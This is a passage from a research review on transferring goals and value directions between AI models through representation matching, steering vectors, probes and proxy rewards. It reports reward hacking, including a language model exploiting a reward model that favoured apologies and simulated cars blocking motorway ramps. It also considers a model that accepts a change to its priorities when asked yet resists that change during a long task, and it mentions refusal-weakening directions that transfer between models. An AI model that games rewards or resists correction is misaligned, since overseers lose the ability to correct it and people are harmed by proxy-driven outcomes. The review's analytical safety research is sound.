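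With surgery at (3, 1), all six distances are different, so two models that agreed exactly would have only one perfect matching. Models A and B agree almost exactly, with no point differing by more than 0.2 between them. Their lists of distances have a correlation of 0.996 with the correct pairs, but a correlation of 1 with the mirror image, which matches surgery with the useless operation and exercise with no treatment. A procedure that chooses the best fit would therefore choose the mirror image and reverse the goal.

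A simple inequality gives a margin of safety. Let E be the disagreement between the two models' distance tables under the right matching (the square root of the summed squared differences). For any wrong matching, let Δ be the difference, measured in the same way, between A's table and A's own table after the same reshuffling. An exact symmetry has Δ = 0. The right matching has a mismatch of E, and the wrong one has a mismatch of at least Δ − E. The right matching therefore wins whenever

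Δ > 2E for every wrong matching

The irregular quadrilateral has a smallest Δ of about 0.86. If B differs from it only in placing the useless operation at (−2.2, 1), E is about 0.27 and the right matching is sure to win. The wrong matching with the smallest Δ swaps "no treatment" and "useless operation". This mistake would barely matter if the goal were better health, but it would matter if the goal were lower cost.

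Part of E is sampling noise, which shrinks as the samples grow. For nearly Gaussian data, the standard error of the skewness is about √(6/n), or 0.015 for the roughly 26,000 texts per model that Dar used. The skewed health coordinate in the earlier example has a skewness of 1.5, which even a small sample would reveal. If a direction's skewness were only 0.005, the estimate could have either sign, and other features of the data would have to determine which way the direction points. The rest of E is real disagreement between the models, which more data won't remove. Such disagreement may explain the result for molecules in Yin and colleagues' tests, where a fairly good rotation existed but wrong maps scored higher.

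A goal expressed as a direction may need less precision than a full matching. In the setting that Even and colleagues study, recovering nearly every match among 10,000 points in a plane requires noise well below 0.01, because the points are so crowded. The rotation can be recovered approximately at much higher noise, since confusing two close neighbours hardly changes it. These limits concern only the information in the data. Computation is a separate difficulty, because no known algorithm finds the best matching efficiently in general.

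### Matching concepts

Roads and Love also measured how common their misleading mappings are. They added a third system, built from sounds that occur together in video clips, to the text and image systems. They sampled matchings of known accuracy rather than searching for the best one, which tests whether the information is present but not whether an algorithm could find it.

Alignment strength is 1 if no wrong matching scores higher than the right one and 0 if all of them do. For sets of ten concepts, it averaged 0.50 between text and images, and adding sounds as a third system raised it to 0.61. For 59 concepts, it was about 0.95 with either two or three systems. Even at 0.95, some wrong matchings scored higher than the right one, and 59 concepts allow about 10^80 matchings.

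The choice of concepts also matters. If every concept is equally similar to every other, all matchings fit equally well. Roads and Love found that the words children learn earliest form systems that are unusually easy to align. For the smallest sets, these words had an alignment strength of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for random words.

Their most relevant result for goals concerns small errors. They took the correct matching and swapped two concepts, chosen from birds, musical instruments and fruits. Swapping concepts from different groups lowered the agreement between the tables by 1.31% on average, while swapping two from the same group, such as an apple and a pear, lowered it by only 0.16%. It's reassuring that absurd errors lower the agreement most, but the evidence against confusing two similar concepts is weak.

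### Matching colours

Studies of colour perception come closer to a complete test, because they search for the matching as well as scoring it. The Gromov-Wasserstein method takes two tables of distances, D and D′, and chooses weights Γᵢₖ, the extent to which item i in one table corresponds to item k in the other, to minimise

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

over all i, j, k and l. Items that are close together in one table should then correspond to items that are close together in the other. In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), this method matched 93 colours between people with typical colour vision, using only their judgments of how similar the colours are.

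*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) compared people with language models. In the study, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated the similarity of pairs of colours on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from their web colour codes. The study also included RGB and LAB, two standard systems for describing colours by three numbers. For each comparison, the researchers ran the search 500 times and kept the result with the smallest mismatch, so they needed no known pairs to choose a run.

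| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation with known pairs | Colours matched without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The correlations for GPT-4 and LAB are close, but the method matched 85 of the 93 colours for GPT-4 and only 4 for LAB. Guessing would match 1.1%, or about one colour. GPT-4 and colour-blind people had a correlation of 0.67, but the method matched only one colour between them. A correlation computed from known pairs can therefore be high even when the method fails to recover those pairs. GPT-3.5's errors were less serious, because they tended to match a colour with a similar one.

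Kawakita and colleagues think that a subtle structural difference caused by colour blindness probably prevented the match between the two groups of people. A near-symmetry may be part of the explanation. If reds and greens lie closer together for colour-blind people, swapping them leaves most distances nearly unchanged. The search may also have missed a better matching, since the method can't guarantee finding the best one. The successful match has limits too, because the tables are averages over hundreds of people, which removes much of the noise in a single person's ratings.

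Colours are also a favourable case. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the same method to people's visual judgments and verbal descriptions of materials. The two structures matched by broad category but not item by item.

### A whole vocabulary and a few value terms

A goal usually depends on a few concepts, such as harm, honesty and consent. Matching only these concepts would be unreliable because small sets have little structure. Roads and Love point out that two concepts alone have no distinguishing structure, since swapping "good" and "bad" leaves the distance between them unchanged. They found that a matching's score correlated only weakly with its accuracy for ten concepts, but the correlation was 0.67 for 30.

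Matching the whole vocabulary first and then looking up the value terms should work better than matching the value terms alone, because the other words help identify them. If the two models agreed exactly and the full table had no symmetry, every word would have a unique counterpart. But when the models disagree, a matching can be right for almost every word and still be wrong about the value terms.

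Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 words and a matching exchanges two of them. This affects only 1,996 of the 499,500 distances, or 0.4%, and if the two words are similar, most of those change very little. The total score barely changes, and accuracy is still 99.8%. Exchanging "honest" and "sincere" would do little harm. But models that learn from text can also place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, because they fit many of the same sentences, and exchanging those would reverse a goal that depends on them.

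Landmarks such as "praise" help distinguish "good" from "bad" only if "good" is closer to them than "bad" is in both models, by a margin larger than the discrepancy between the models. High average accuracy on ordinary words doesn't establish this. The value terms themselves would have to be checked, which requires known pairs.

### Models with less in common

The strongest successes so far involve models that learned from similar human text. The five encoders that Dar matched have between 109 and 278 million parameters, and all build on earlier language models (BERT, RoBERTa or T5). He also drew the sentences for both models from a single collection. These conditions affect the quality of the representations and also whether the symmetry argument applies. That argument assumes that R maps A's distribution onto B's, which requires the two models' inputs to have the same mix of subjects.

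When the mix of cases differs between the two models' data, the features that broke a symmetry can select the wrong map. In the skewed example, A's data contained a few large successes among many mild disappointments. Suppose B represents health the same way, but its data contain a few large failures among many mild successes, so that its health coordinate is −4 for one treatment in five and 1 for the rest. The map that reverses the axis then carries A's cloud exactly onto B's, and the true map does not. If we used this best-fitting map to translate the goal of improving patients' health from A to B, it would become the goal of making patients worse, even though the two models represent each treatment identically.

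An AI system that learned mainly from its own experiments or from simulations could differ from a language model in this way, and it might also have concepts that no human text contains. The colour results suggest that even a small difference may prevent a match. Colour-blind participants rated the same colours in the same study, but a difference in their eyes was apparently enough to stop them matching everyone else. Kawakita and colleagues also note that GPT-4 probably learned mostly from English and that their participants came from an English-speaking region, so a shared language may explain part of the match between GPT-4 and the participants.

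## Have goals or value-related directions been transferred between models?

Researchers have moved steering vectors, probes and whole controllers from one model to another. Some of the steering vectors were for traits that matter for AI safety, such as accepting correction from people. These experiments come closest to transferring a goal, but all of them relied on known pairs or a trained adapter, so none tests whether structure alone could provide the map between models.

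### Steering vectors and a shared vocabulary

Language models of the same family usually divide text into the same tokens, so each token's vector in one model can be paired with its vector in another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) used these pairs to transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes. In each model, Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the output vectors of every two tokens in a set of 20,000. A model uses these vectors to compute the probability of each next token. The similarities were mostly highly correlated between models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but less so within the Gemma 2 family.

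To transfer a steering vector, they randomly sampled 100,000 tokens and used least squares to fit a matrix A that maps the source model's output vectors to the target model's. (GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so its sample must have been smaller.) They then added αAv to the target model's activations, where v is the source model's steering vector and α sets the strength.

The map is fitted to output vectors, but the steering happens in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the map still works there because each layer adds its result to what the previous layers computed, so a vector added earlier partly survives to the output.

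The Llama 3 experiments used existing vectors for traits such as corrigibility (willingness to let people change the system's goals), sycophancy, survival instinct and a preference for immediate rewards. They tested each vector on two-answer questions, such as whether to take a million dollars today or a billion dollars in a year, and measured how likely the model was to choose the answer that shows the trait. In most cases, vectors from the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters shifted the 8-billion-parameter model's answers in much the same way as its own vectors did. In GPT-2, subtracting a transferred vector for toxic language usually reduced toxicity about as much as subtracting the model's own vector.

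The transferred vectors also kept some recognisable meaning. When Lee and colleagues reversed the 8-billion-parameter model's vector for short-sightedness and transferred it to the 3-billion-parameter model, the nearest tokens included "Wait" and "waiting", along with "two" and "three".

These results are encouraging because the traits resemble goal content. But a choice between two written answers is a weak test of a goal. A model could choose the answer that accepts a change to its priorities and still resist that change during a long task. The models in each family probably also learned from much of the same text, as Lee and colleagues assume.

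### Probes and features in larger models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran 180,000 samples of ordinary web text through two models of the same family. They then fitted an affine map in each direction, with a penalty if mapping a vector to the other model and back changed it. They did this with two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. For Gemma 2, they used up to 128 tokens from each sample, giving up to 23 million matched vectors.

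They transferred steering vectors and probes differently, as the earlier formulas for a stretched space require. They used the upward map to take steering vectors from the small model to the large one. For a probe w, they mapped the large model's activations down with a matrix P and applied the probe in the small model's space. Apart from a constant, this is the same as using Pᵀw in the large model.

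On eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe trained on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters worked on the 160-million-parameter model without retraining, with accuracy similar to that of a probe trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder also did better than chance on most tasks, but they needed retraining for tasks about computer code and languages.

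A carried probe misses distinctions that the receiving model represents but the source model does not. Suppose a small model represents medical treatments by health gain and cost, and a large model adds a third coordinate for the patient's consent. If the downward map drops the third coordinate, the goal (1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0), which gives a treatment the same score whether or not the patient agreed to it. This would matter if people wrote a goal using a small model they understood and then carried it to a more capable one.

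Whole sparse autoencoders transferred less well than probes. The autoencoder for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model left 21% of the variation in that model's activations unexplained, and this rose to 42% when Chen and colleagues transferred it to the 9-billion-parameter model. In the Pythia models, starting from a transferred autoencoder still took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch to reach a high level of accuracy.

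Chen and colleagues also compared features that respond to the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, with features that respond to its content, such as food or animals. In GPT-2, the structural features transferred more consistently. The content features tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Features for concepts such as harm and honesty respond to content, so they could fall into either group.

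### Common and rare directions

Chen and colleagues' steering experiment shows most clearly how uneven transfer can be. They computed a vector that makes a Gemma model answer in another language by subtracting the model's average activation on English text from its average on text in that language. They then transferred the vector from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion-parameter one and gave the larger model 163 English prompts. The table shows how often the response was in the intended language.

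| Language | Larger model's own vector | Vector carried from the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

The larger model's own vectors for French and Italian mostly failed, so they are a poor standard for judging the transferred ones. For Greek and Czech, however, the larger model clearly has a direction that works, and the transferred vector did not match it. Greek transferred better from the larger model to the smaller, where the transferred vector worked 48% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model's own vector.

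Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web text, most likely because a map fitted mostly to English is based on few examples of where Greek lies in each model. Bangachev and colleagues found a similar pattern in the representations of rare words. If this applies to goals, the paired data need to cover the concepts the goal depends on.

The experiment also used labelled data from the receiving model. Chen and colleagues transferred only the direction of each steering vector and recalculated its strength from the larger model's activations on text in the intended language.

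Vectors for following instructions about response format transferred less well, especially from the small model to the large one. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these vectors at the end of the prompt, close to special markers that were absent from the map's training data.

### Combining several layers

All these methods match one layer of the source model with one layer of the target. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let each target layer draw on several source layers. If xⱼ is the source model's vector at layer j, their estimate of the target's vector at layer ℓ is

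x̂ℓ = g( Σⱼ αℓⱼ xⱼ )

where g is a small network that converts vectors from one space to the other. The weights αℓⱼ add up to 1 for each target layer and can change from one input to the next. They fitted such maps between seven language models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The paired data were small, at most 1,030 conversations for each pair of models.

They tested the maps on a hallucination probe, which predicts whether a model's answer to a trivia question is wrong. The map converts the other model's activations into the space of the model the probe was trained on, and the probe is applied there. The score is the AUC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5.

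| Activations carried | Matching layers by relative depth | Combining layers |
|---|---|---|
| Between models of similar size | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| From a larger model to a smaller one | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| From a smaller model to a larger one | 0.664 | 0.693 |

Combining layers helped a little. The results include pairs of models from different families, which Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did not test. But an overseer could not rely on a probe with an AUC below 0.7. Errors in the map may not be the only cause of the low AUC. Hallucination is hard to detect even within one model, and a probe that has learned which questions one model gets wrong may be less useful for another model that gets different questions wrong.

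Directions that weaken a model's refusals can also move between models, and Sudakov and colleagues warn of misuse.

### A safety direction for image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred a value-related direction much further from its source. They started with 1,000 pairs of image descriptions that differ in one unsafe detail. In one pair, the safe description has a man lying still on a pavement at night, and the unsafe one has a bloodied corpse there instead. For each pair, they subtracted a language model's representation of the unsafe description from its representation of the safe one, then averaged the differences. The source models were Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

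They then ran 27,000 harmless texts through both the language model and an image generator, and fitted a map between the two sets of vectors, using no unsafe examples from the generator. They used the map to transfer the safety direction, added it to the generator's activations, and tried 4,703 prompts from a collection that tends to produce unsafe images. The table shows how often automatic detectors flagged the images when Llama 3.1 was the source model.

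| Vector added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Computed in the generator from unsafe examples | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Carried by a linear map | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Carried by an orthogonal map | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

On the two Flux models, the transferred directions reduced the number of unsafe images by more than half, while a random vector hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the directions kept their meaning. On the other two generators, a random vector also reduced unsafe images considerably, so some of the improvement there may come simply from disturbing the generator.

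The orthogonal map reached 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo, but image quality fell sharply. Poppi and colleagues measured quality by FID, a distance between the generated images and a set of reference images. FID rose from 31.7 without steering to 73.5 with the orthogonal map, compared with 42.2 for the linear map and 45.8 for a random vector. The linear map still did better than a random vector on both safety and quality.

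They also transferred the direction to a video generator. With the orthogonal map, the share of flagged videos fell from about 75% to 7%. The 75% was measured with the direction added in reverse, which makes videos less safe, so the improvement over an unmodified generator was smaller than this drop.

Each generator reads the prompt with a text encoder, and the steering takes place in that encoder. The direction therefore moved from one text model to another, often one with a very different design, and the images changed as a result. Poppi and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as transfer between different modalities. The experiment doesn't show that a language model and a vision model represent danger in the same way.

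It does show that a map can carry a concept that its paired data were meant to leave out. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an adapter between vision and language mostly failed on concepts missing from the pairs, such as pizza. Two text encoders are probably more alike than a vision model and a language model. The harmless texts also included Wikipedia articles, which may mention war and injury often enough to help.

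### Controllers in simulated games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its network can be divided into an encoder, which turns images into vectors, and a controller, which turns those vectors into actions. The controller contains what the agent has learned about pursuing its task, so moving it to another encoder is a kind of goal transfer.

Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, did this with relative representations in CarRacing, a simple top-down game in which a car earns points for progress around a track. They trained agents with different grass colours, a more distant camera, or different tasks, such as driving slowly or using controls in a different order. The anchors were matching frames, made by recolouring an image or by replaying the same actions on the same track in both settings. The anchors' vectors change as the encoder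 trains, so the researchers averaged them over time to keep training stable.

This approach requires training a new controller on relative representations. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by using the matched frames to fit an affine map between existing agents. The table gives average scores for some of the combinations, alongside the score of an ordinary agent trained as a whole in the same setting.

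| Encoder from | Controller from | Joined directly | Relative representations | Fitted map | Trained as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red grass | Green grass | 157 | 810 | 859 | 854 |
| Green grass | Red grass | 167 | 787 | 786 | 829 |
| Distant camera | Green grass | 152 | 527 | 714 | 872 |
| Green grass | Slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 |
| Green grass | Reordered controls | 106 | 781 | 846 | 879 |

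With a fitted map, most combinations scored close to an agent trained as a whole. The poor result for slow driving with relative representations at least partly reflects a low starting point, since an agent trained that way on that task scored only 624 even before its parts were exchanged.

Combining encoders and controllers from different agents also saves training time. With four visual settings and four tasks, Maiorca estimates that reusing parts from a few trained agents for all 16 combinations saves 75% of the time. Training one agent on several grass colours did not make its encoder reusable in this way, and joining it to another agent's controller failed almost completely.

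The method did much worse in LunarLander, a game where the agent has to land a spacecraft, although it still beat joining the parts directly. Ricciardi and colleagues think that a small mismatch between the two spaces can push the craft off course and make it crash. An agent's errors can accumulate because each one changes the situation in which it acts next, whereas a classifier's error affects only one answer.

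These are the most complete transfers of purposeful behaviour, but the conditions were very favourable. The two agents played the same game, and every frame in one setting had an exact counterpart in the other. The experiments also don't test what happens when a system optimises a transferred goal, because a trained controller reacts to situations in a fixed way and doesn't search for the highest-scoring outcome.

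### Models that predict the results of actions

An agent that plans needs a world model, which predicts what its actions will do. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* whether such models converge. Each of their models has a fixed image encoder and a six-layer predictor, which learns to predict the encoder's representation of the next frame from earlier frames and actions. They trained predictors with several encoders on five simulated tasks, then used mutual kNN to compare each predictor with the one from the strongest planner, which used a small version of DINOv2 as its encoder.

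Over ten rounds of training, predictors built on two other transformers, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to this reference on most tasks, but the predictor built on a ResNet did not. Similarity between the image encoders doesn't explain the trend, because similarity usually fell when the images' representations first passed through the predictors and rose again as the predictors learned. With longer training, it sometimes fell or levelled off.

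Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet's failure to converge to its architecture. But its world model also performed worst on four of the five tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of ability.

They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another with small trained adapters and measured how often the combined model could plan its way to a goal.

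| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

By themselves, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded every time in PointMaze, and 90% and 86% of the time in Wall. The MAE model succeeded 88% of the time in PointMaze and 56% in Wall. Li and colleagues think its early layers lack information that the other models need for planning in Wall, and that an adapter cannot restore this information. The planner also feeds each prediction into the next, so errors grow.

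Their own measure, the combined model's success rate divided by the product of the two original rates, makes the results look better than this. If two models each succeeded half the time, a combined model that succeeded a quarter of the time would get a perfect score.

De Blanc's proposal for translating goals also depended on matching how two models predict the results of actions, so agreement of this kind is relevant. But no goal was translated here. The planner receives a picture of the desired end state, converts it to a vector z_g, and looks for actions that make the predicted final state ẑ as close to it as possible:

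cost = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

A picture can serve as the goal when the desired outcome is a position in a maze, but it would be much harder to supply a picture of honesty or consent.

### Traits that pass through training data

A trait can also move between models without anyone fitting a map. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues trained one model on another's outputs and found that a trait could pass from one to the other if they shared an initialisation, but generally not otherwise.

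Two models with the same initialisation start with identical coordinates, so a change to one model's weights can have a similar effect in the other. The trait did not pass between similar models with different initialisations, as it should have if convergent structure were enough to carry it. This is some evidence against relying on shared structure, but only for transfer without a fitted map, since such a map might still have connected those models.

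### Learning human values from similar concepts

Similar structure may be useful even if nobody uses it to transfer a finished goal. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied agents that learn values from human judgments. People rated short descriptions of actions on ten aspects of human values, including ethics, honesty and fairness. An agent then repeatedly chose an action and received a reward based on those ratings. The researchers also collected similarity judgments of the actions from people and several language models.

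Agents whose similarity judgments were closer to people's explored more safely and generalised better. This makes sense because an agent has to guess the value of an action it has never tried from the values of similar ones. If it learns that reading a friend's diary is wrong and regards reading their private messages as similar, it can avoid reading the messages without having to try it. If it instead groups actions by whether they involve paper, it may conclude that reading a newspaper is wrong and reading the messages is fine.

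In this setting, people don't need to translate a goal from one model to another, because they assign values directly to the agent's own representations through their judgments. Human-like structure can make each judgment more informative, but the agent still has to receive the judgments.

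## Does an accurate translation keep a goal safe?

The transfer experiments mostly tested translated directions on ordinary questions, prompts and games. A system that optimises a goal looks for the best outcome it can reach, and that outcome may be far from ordinary. Average accuracy on ordinary outcomes is therefore a poor guide to the harm such a system could do.

### A rare direction

Suppose two models each represent an outcome as two numbers that average zero across the data. The first number has a variance of 0.99, and the second, called u, has a variance of 0.01. In the medical examples, u might be the patient's consent, which hardly varies if patients consented to nearly every treatment in the data. Someone recovers a map between the two models that is perfect except that it reverses the sign of u.

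An outcome that belongs at (x, y) then lands at (x, −y), a squared error of (2y)². The mean squared error is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, or 4% of the total variance, so the map is very accurate by the usual standards.

Suppose the goal is w = (0.6, 0.8), with most of its weight on u. In the first model's terms, the translated goal is ŵ = (0.6, −0.8). If the system can bring about any outcome within distance 1 of the centre, it will choose the one furthest in the direction of ŵ, which is (0.6, −0.8). The true value of that outcome is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.28. The system could have achieved a value of 1 at (0.6, 0.8), and doing nothing would have given 0.

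A lower average error would not necessarily help. If u had a variance of 0.0001, the mean squared error would be 0.0004, but the system would still choose the same outcome.

The same average error can also be nearly harmless. A map that rotates everything about 11.5 degrees too far moves each point by a fifth of its distance from the centre, so its mean squared error is also 0.04. But the translated goal is only 11.5 degrees off, so the system reaches a true value of cos 11.5°, or 0.98.

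### How much a linear goal can lose

For linear goals there is a simple limit on the loss. Let e = ŵ − w be the error in the goal vector, x* the best available outcome and x̂ the outcome the system chooses. If every available outcome lies within a distance r of the centre, then

w·x* − w·x̂ ≤ 2r|e|

The system chose x̂, so ŵ·x̂ is at least as large as ŵ·x*. Replacing ŵ with w changes each score by at most r|e|, so x̂ can be worse than x* by at most twice that. In the example, |e| is 1.6, so the limit is 3.2, and the actual loss is 1.28.

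Similar results exist for reinforcement learning. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the distance between two reward functions limits regret, which is how far a system falls short of the best it could have done. *STARC* (2023) defines distances that give both upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, so a large distance always means that high regret is possible.

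Average error on the data can also bound the loss, but only very loosely. If the translated scores have a root-mean-square error of ε and the data have a standard deviation of at least s in every direction, then |e| is at most ε/s. In the example, ε is 0.16 and s is 0.1, so the bound is 1.6. Real embedding spaces have hundreds of directions, and if the data hardly vary along some of them, s is tiny and the bound is useless.

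When the available outcomes fill a ball of radius r and both goal vectors have length 1, the loss is exactly r(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the goals. A 5-degree error therefore loses 0.4% of the best value. In the earlier treatment example, an error of the same size made a system choose a useless treatment with a cost of 100 because its options were more limited. It could choose an expensive treatment at a distance of 100, but no treatment at that distance improved health. If it could have reached every point within a distance of 100, the same faulty goal would have led it to a health gain of 99.6.

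The set of options may also have corners. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent's possible behaviours as a shape with flat faces, where some corner always maximises a linear reward. Suppose the corners are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true goal is 2a + b. Any translated goal that puts positive weight on a, and more on a than on b, leads to (1, 0), with no loss. Once b has more weight than a, the choice jumps to (0, 1), which has half the true value.

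Karwowski and colleagues tested randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder.

### Optimising an imperfect proxy

A translated goal is a proxy, a stand-in for the goal people actually have. Research on proxies shows which errors are dangerous.

One such error is leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, a total of 20. If no quantity can go below zero, a system that maximises the sum of the first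 two ends with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the others, a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rose at first and then fell below its starting value, whichever two quantities were rewarded.

They also prove that optimising any fixed proxy that omits a quantity eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. This holds if the omitted quantity can fall low enough and if pushing any quantity far enough loses more value than it gains. A translation can produce such a proxy when the source model lacks a concept, as in the earlier example of a small model with no coordinate for consent.

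A goal that includes every quantity can still fail if the weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the weights are wrong, the agent may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that can take any continuous shape. Suppose a test requires the proxy to be close to the true goal on all but a tiny share of sampled states. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst possible state when a system optimises it fully. They construct such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the true goal at its worst point, where a random sample will probably miss it. They acknowledge that this proxy is unnatural and that their proof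 doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. A linear goal can't have a narrow spike, because an error in one direction affects every outcome that varies in that direction. This is a good reason to keep a translated goal simple where possible.

In some environments, a modest error at a single state can be enough to keep an agent from pursuing the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy reward is correct everywhere except at one intermediate state, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the real goal. After reaching the real goal, the agent must wait a very long time before it can try again, so it earns more proxy reward on average by staying at the intermediate state.

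Experiments confirm that proxies can fail this way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested five proxies that correlated with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for instance, higher average speed usually goes with shorter commutes. But when self-driving cars learned to maximise average speed, they blocked the motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the true reward (higher is better).

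| Task | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy optimised close to ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a toy world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Free optimisation did worse than ordinary behaviour on every task, and adding a penalty for unusual behaviour reversed this. But the last column shows the best result from several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't observe the true reward would need another way to choose the strength.

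Language models have the same problem when they learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model learned to exploit this, and its training collapsed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that, across training methods and model sizes, the score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then falls.

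More data allows harder optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, then selected the responses that these scored highest. The largest true gain was roughly proportional to

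√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimised system departs from the original one. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. If the formula held exactly, doubling the gain attainable with 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion. These comparisons are judgments of quality, not matched vectors, but the result suggests that a modest set of known pairs may justify only modest optimisation of a translated goal.

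### Outcomes unlike the data

In the rare-direction example, the standard deviation along u is 0.1, so the outcome at (0.6, −0.8) is eight standard deviations from the average. Optimisation moved the system to this outcome, but the data used to fit the map would almost certainly contain nothing like it, so nobody had tested the map there.

Keeping the system closer to the data reduces the damage. If it can move at most three standard deviations along u, its best choice under the translated goal is about (0.95, −0.3), with a true value of 0.33. This is less than the 0.81 it would reach with a correct goal under the same limit, but better than doing nothing.

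Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this kind. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour, and we measure both gains in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from ordinary behaviour. It is zero if nothing changes, and N − 1 if the system restricts itself evenly to one in N of the ordinary outcomes.

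In the rare-direction example, r is 0.965. If the data are Gaussian and the system picks at random from the tenth of ordinary outcomes with the highest translated scores, the proxy gain is about 1.75, χ² is 9, and the formula guarantees a true gain of about 1 standard deviation. If the system picks from the top thousandth, χ² is 999 and the formula no longer guarantees any gain. A system that picks at random from a top fraction is called a quantilizer, and Cross and colleagues suggest such designs as an alternative to full optimisation. However, measuring r requires true scores for a sample of outcomes, so someone with no paired data or labels cannot use the guarantee.

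Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They prove that a fixed goal needs an enormous amount of information about human preferences to be safe for a sufficiently capable system. This result depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others. But they also show that a little information can support some improvement if the system optimises gently enough, which they call Goldilocks' law. An imperfect translation could therefore be useful in a system with limited power to act on it.

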